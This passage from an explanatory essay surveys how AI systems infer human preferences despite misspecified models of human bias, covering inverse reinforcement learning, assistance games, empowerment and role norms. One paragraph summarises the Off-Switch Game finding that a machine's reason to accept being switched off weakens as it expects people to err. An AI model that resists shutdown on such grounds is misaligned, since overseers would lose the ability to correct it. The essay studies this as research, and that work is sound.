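A correctly modelled bias can also help the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case in which rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the learner cannot infer her preference from her route. An over-optimistic person risks falling in and heads for the reward she prefers.

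### Which wrong assumptions do harm

No planner a designer writes down will match a real person exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mismatches are harmless. Suppose the person's true planner g turns her reward function R into behaviour, and the learner interprets that behaviour using an assumed planner f. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The mismatch is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R.

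They prove that this happens exactly when the true planner acts as the assumed planner would under a harmlessly altered reward function. The harmless alterations are multiplying all rewards by a positive number, reward shaping, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

A wrong value of β is harmless in this sense, as long as it is positive, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. The scale matters when the learner has to weigh one person's rewards against another's.

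Sometimes the learner needs only the best option in each situation, not a full ranking of policies. Assuming noisy rationality then works for many more kinds of mistake, because the learner takes the person's most frequent choice to be the best one, and mistakes matter only if they make her choose a worse option most often. The assumption still fails for the procrastinator, who waits on twenty days when she should file.

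Measuring how much harm other mismatches do requires a way to compare two reward functions. The numerical difference between them is a poor measure. Rewards of 2 for cake and 1 for salad imply the same choices as rewards of 200 and 100, despite the large difference, while changing rewards of 0.01 and 0 to 0 and 0.01 reverses the choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure that first removes the harmless differences. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and can be as high as 1 when they are opposites. By this measure, they find that a very mild mistake about the planner can cause a very large mistake about the reward.

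A learner that assumes the wrong level of patience can misjudge how much a person values something. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a treat worth 1 today and a benefit to her health in 100 days. If her daily discount factor is 0.99, the benefit must be worth 2.7 to her, but a learner that assumes 0.98 will conclude that it is worth 7.5. A small nudge can also reverse the ranking a learner infers when two options are close. Someone who would normally choose salad over cake 51% of the time may choose it only 49% of the time when the cake is nearer the till, and a learner that ignores the placement will conclude that she prefers cake.

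Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They agree that someone could construct tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, making the model more accurate reliably improves the inference.

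Skalse and Abate object that this result uses the plain difference between reward functions and assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, a technical condition, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether it normally holds. The two results are compatible because one concerns the worst case and the other a well-behaved case. But a designer can't tell which case she is in by checking how well her model predicts behaviour, because a model with the wrong planner can fit the behaviour perfectly.

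### Learning the biases from data

A designer who doesn't trust her own list of biases could have the machine learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a small grid towards squares they liked. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid them, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the simulated people also made random errors.

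A neural network served as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. When the researchers knew the rewards, they could adjust the network until it reproduced the observed behaviour. They could also keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched what someone did.

Shah and colleagues assumed that each person plans the same way on similar maps. This rules out a planner that is different on every map, but the learner could still infer the opposite of the person's preferences. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately. One version gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, which it used to learn the planner. The other gave it no rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

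They scored each method by how much reward someone could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most possible:

| How the learner treats the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it along with the rewards, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
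| Learns it along with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The version without a near-optimal start learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the walls were rearranged and the rewards left unchanged, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, while the version with that start predicted 64%. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

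Learning the planner also worsened performance, because the network could only approximate exact planning. When the simulated person acted optimally, an exact planner with the right assumption scored 98.1%, and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Better networks should reduce the loss, but they would still need known rewards or to start from a near-optimal planner.

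The simulated people also suited the method. Most were fairly good at reaching their goals, and each had the same bias on every map. A real person's biases may vary between tasks, so that she plans her holidays carefully but her lunches badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a constant bias is a strong assumption and that they tested no real people.

A designer can specify the kind of mistake people make and learn its size from data, which is a middle option between assuming a bias and learning the whole planner. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* does this for limited thinking. It models people as working towards a good plan but stopping after a certain amount of computation, and it estimates that amount together with their goals. This needs far fewer assumptions than a complete list of biases, but it would still misinterpret the behaviour of someone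 who thinks for a long time and then gives in to temptation.

### Treating one part as known

Economists often assume one part of the explanation for a person's behaviour so that they can infer the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. A player's choice depends on how much she wants to win and on how she thinks each serve affects her chances. The researchers assumed that winning the game is worth 1 to her and losing it 0. They also restricted the form her beliefs could take. They could then infer from her serves how she thought aiming in each direction affected her chances.

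We assume that professional tennis players are trying to win because we know the purpose of professional tennis, and few people would dispute that assumption. Making the same assumption about a father playing his six-year-old would lead to wrong conclusions about how to serve, because he may be serving gently on purpose.

According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction and set the value of giving up on a story at zero. This let them estimate how much readers valued each further episode, and they used the estimates to compare pricing plans, such as charging for gripping episodes and giving weaker ones away.

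Rawat and Rust warn that fixing a value this way is "far from innocuous". Giving up on a story may bring relief or a nagging wish to know the ending. If it does, the model's estimates of the value of reading will be wrong, but it will still fit every choice perfectly. The publisher may discover the mistake only after changing how readers move through a story and finding that they don't respond as predicted.

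Some questions don't require a fixed value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that when a learner is only comparing policies in the same environment, it can use the logarithm of each choice's probability in place of that choice's reward. For a woman who takes salad at 7 lunches in 10, the substitute rewards are ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for salad and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for cake. Salad leads by 0.85, as it did when the learner applied the noisily rational rule with β = 1. The method assumes that rule and a known discount factor.

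### Sharing the person's goal

In all of these methods, the machine watches someone who behaves as if it weren't there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, now called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only she knows that. The machine therefore has a reason to find out, whether by asking her, waiting for her to act, or trying something small and seeing how she responds. It gains nothing from her approval as such, so it has no reason to flatter her.

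Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a person with such a helper shouldn't always act as she would alone. Suppose she values a salad at 0.52 and a slice of cake at 0.48. She picks two items for lunch while a robot watches, and the robot then fills the office fridge with nine salads, nine slices of cake, or five of each. Alone, she would take two salads, worth 1.04. From this the robot learns only that she prefers salad. If it treats every value for salad from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, it expects nine salads to be worth 6.75 and the mixture 5. It buys nine salads, which are worth 4.68 to her. If she takes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 at lunch but can signal that she likes them about equally, and the robot then buys the mixture, which is worth 5 to her.

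A person can use her choice of lunch to show a robot how to stock the fridge, but only if the robot interprets that choice as a message. If she took the cake for a colleague, a robot that expects messages will wrongly fill half the fridge with cake. The robot therefore has to assume something about how her wants lead to actions and how she behaves when she knows it is watching. It also needs a prior on what she might want.

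A machine's view of a person's competence also affects whether it defers to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. That reason gets weaker the more mistakes the machine expects the person to make.

For years, researchers could solve only very simple assistance games, because the machine has to plan while keeping track of everything the person might want. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a much larger one, in which it helps someone build a structure in Minecraft without knowing which structure she has in mind. A neural network predicts her next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its moves. The assistant outperformed others trained by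 imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without planning. In a test with real players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish.

Training took far more games than real people could play, so the assistant trained with a simulated player. It learned how people behave from that simulation, and learned what they might want to build from the buildings in its training. If a real player puts up a temporary scaffold, which no simulated player ever did, the assistant may mistake the scaffold for the intended building and extend it.

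The rules of the game also allow a simulated player who always works against her own wishes. The assistant would then learn to give people the opposite of what they seemed to want. Designers avoid this by choosing a simulated player who tries to get what she wants.

### Giving people more control

Vivek Myers and colleagues try to avoid the problem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much her actions influence what happens next, without estimating what she wants. It learns to predict the futures that follow from her actions, then acts so that those futures depend more on what she does. The method did better than earlier empowerment methods in simple test environments and also worked in a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game.

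In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, we can measure empowerment as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes someone can bring about. A woman who can reach only the salad has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If a robot moves a chair so that she can reach the cake as well, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the robot has helped her whichever food she prefers.

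But control benefits a person only if she uses it to get what she wants. Extra options would give someone who reliably chose what she disliked more chances to harm herself. Myers and colleagues argue that empowerment raises people's rewards on average, but they assume that the person is noisily rational and that her possible goals are spread evenly. The method therefore needs much the same assumption about the planner as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, although it does not have to infer what she wants.

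Maximising empowerment also fails when someone wants fewer options. If she asks the robot to hide the cake until Friday, hiding it cuts her empowerment from 1 bit to 0, so a robot that only maximised empowerment would put the cake back. It would also give Beth, who took the long road to avoid the donut shop, a shortcut past its door. The designer could count the ability to make binding promises as a form of control, but that would require knowledge about temptation that the method was supposed to do without.

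Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as different. If a measure counted every napkin as a separate outcome, a robot that offered forty identical napkins would score highly despite adding nothing worth having.

### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while deciding. Some values may also have no common scale. A woman choosing between a job abroad and living near her parents may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it can't represent her position.

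"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" suggests aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected should be able to negotiate and agree on these norms, even if they want different things. We already judge people in many jobs by the norms of their role. A good pharmacist won't sell prescription drugs to everyone who wants them, and a waiter can serve well without a model of customers' deepest desires.

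At the lunch counter, the norms might be to bring what she orders, answer questions honestly and not push the cake. A robot that follows these norms doesn't have to decide whether her afternoon craving or her morning resolution is her real preference, a problem that several other methods failed to solve.

It still has to understand the order, which requires assumptions about what she believes and means. Many roles also require attention to preferences. A waiter who recommends a dish should choose one she will like, and a doctor should consider what matters to the patient.

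Designers will learn the norms from what people say, approve of and correct. This is also behavioural feedback, so it has the same problems of interpretation. Someone may agree to a norm only because she is tired of discussing it. People may also accept bad norms, as they did for centuries about how servants should behave. The strongest reason to use norms anyway is that people can read them and argue about them, which they can't easily do with a reward function encoded in a neural network.

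### The options compared

| Method | What it assumes about people | Where the assumption comes from | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | They choose better options more often, and their mistakes are random | The designer, because it is simple and roughly right | Repeated temptation or delay looks like a taste for it |
| Models of particular biases | They have the biases on the designer's list | Psychology and economics | A patient person can look like a procrastinator |
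| Learning the planner | They plan the same way on similar tasks, and either they are close to optimal or some of their wants are known | The designer, with details from data | Without a near-optimal start or known wants, the inferred rewards are almost useless |
| Treating one part as known | One reward has a known value | Knowledge of the setting, such as the rules of tennis | The model can fit perfectly when that value is wrong |
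| Assistance games | They behave like the model of a partner, and want something the prior allows | The designer, and any recordings used to build the model | The assistant misreads a partner who acts in unexpected ways |
| Increasing control | They use control to get what they want | The designer | The assistant undoes a commitment someone made on purpose |
| Norms for a role | They mean what they agree to, and the system can understand their instructions | Custom, law and negotiation | Norms can be unjust, conflict, or fail to cover a new case |
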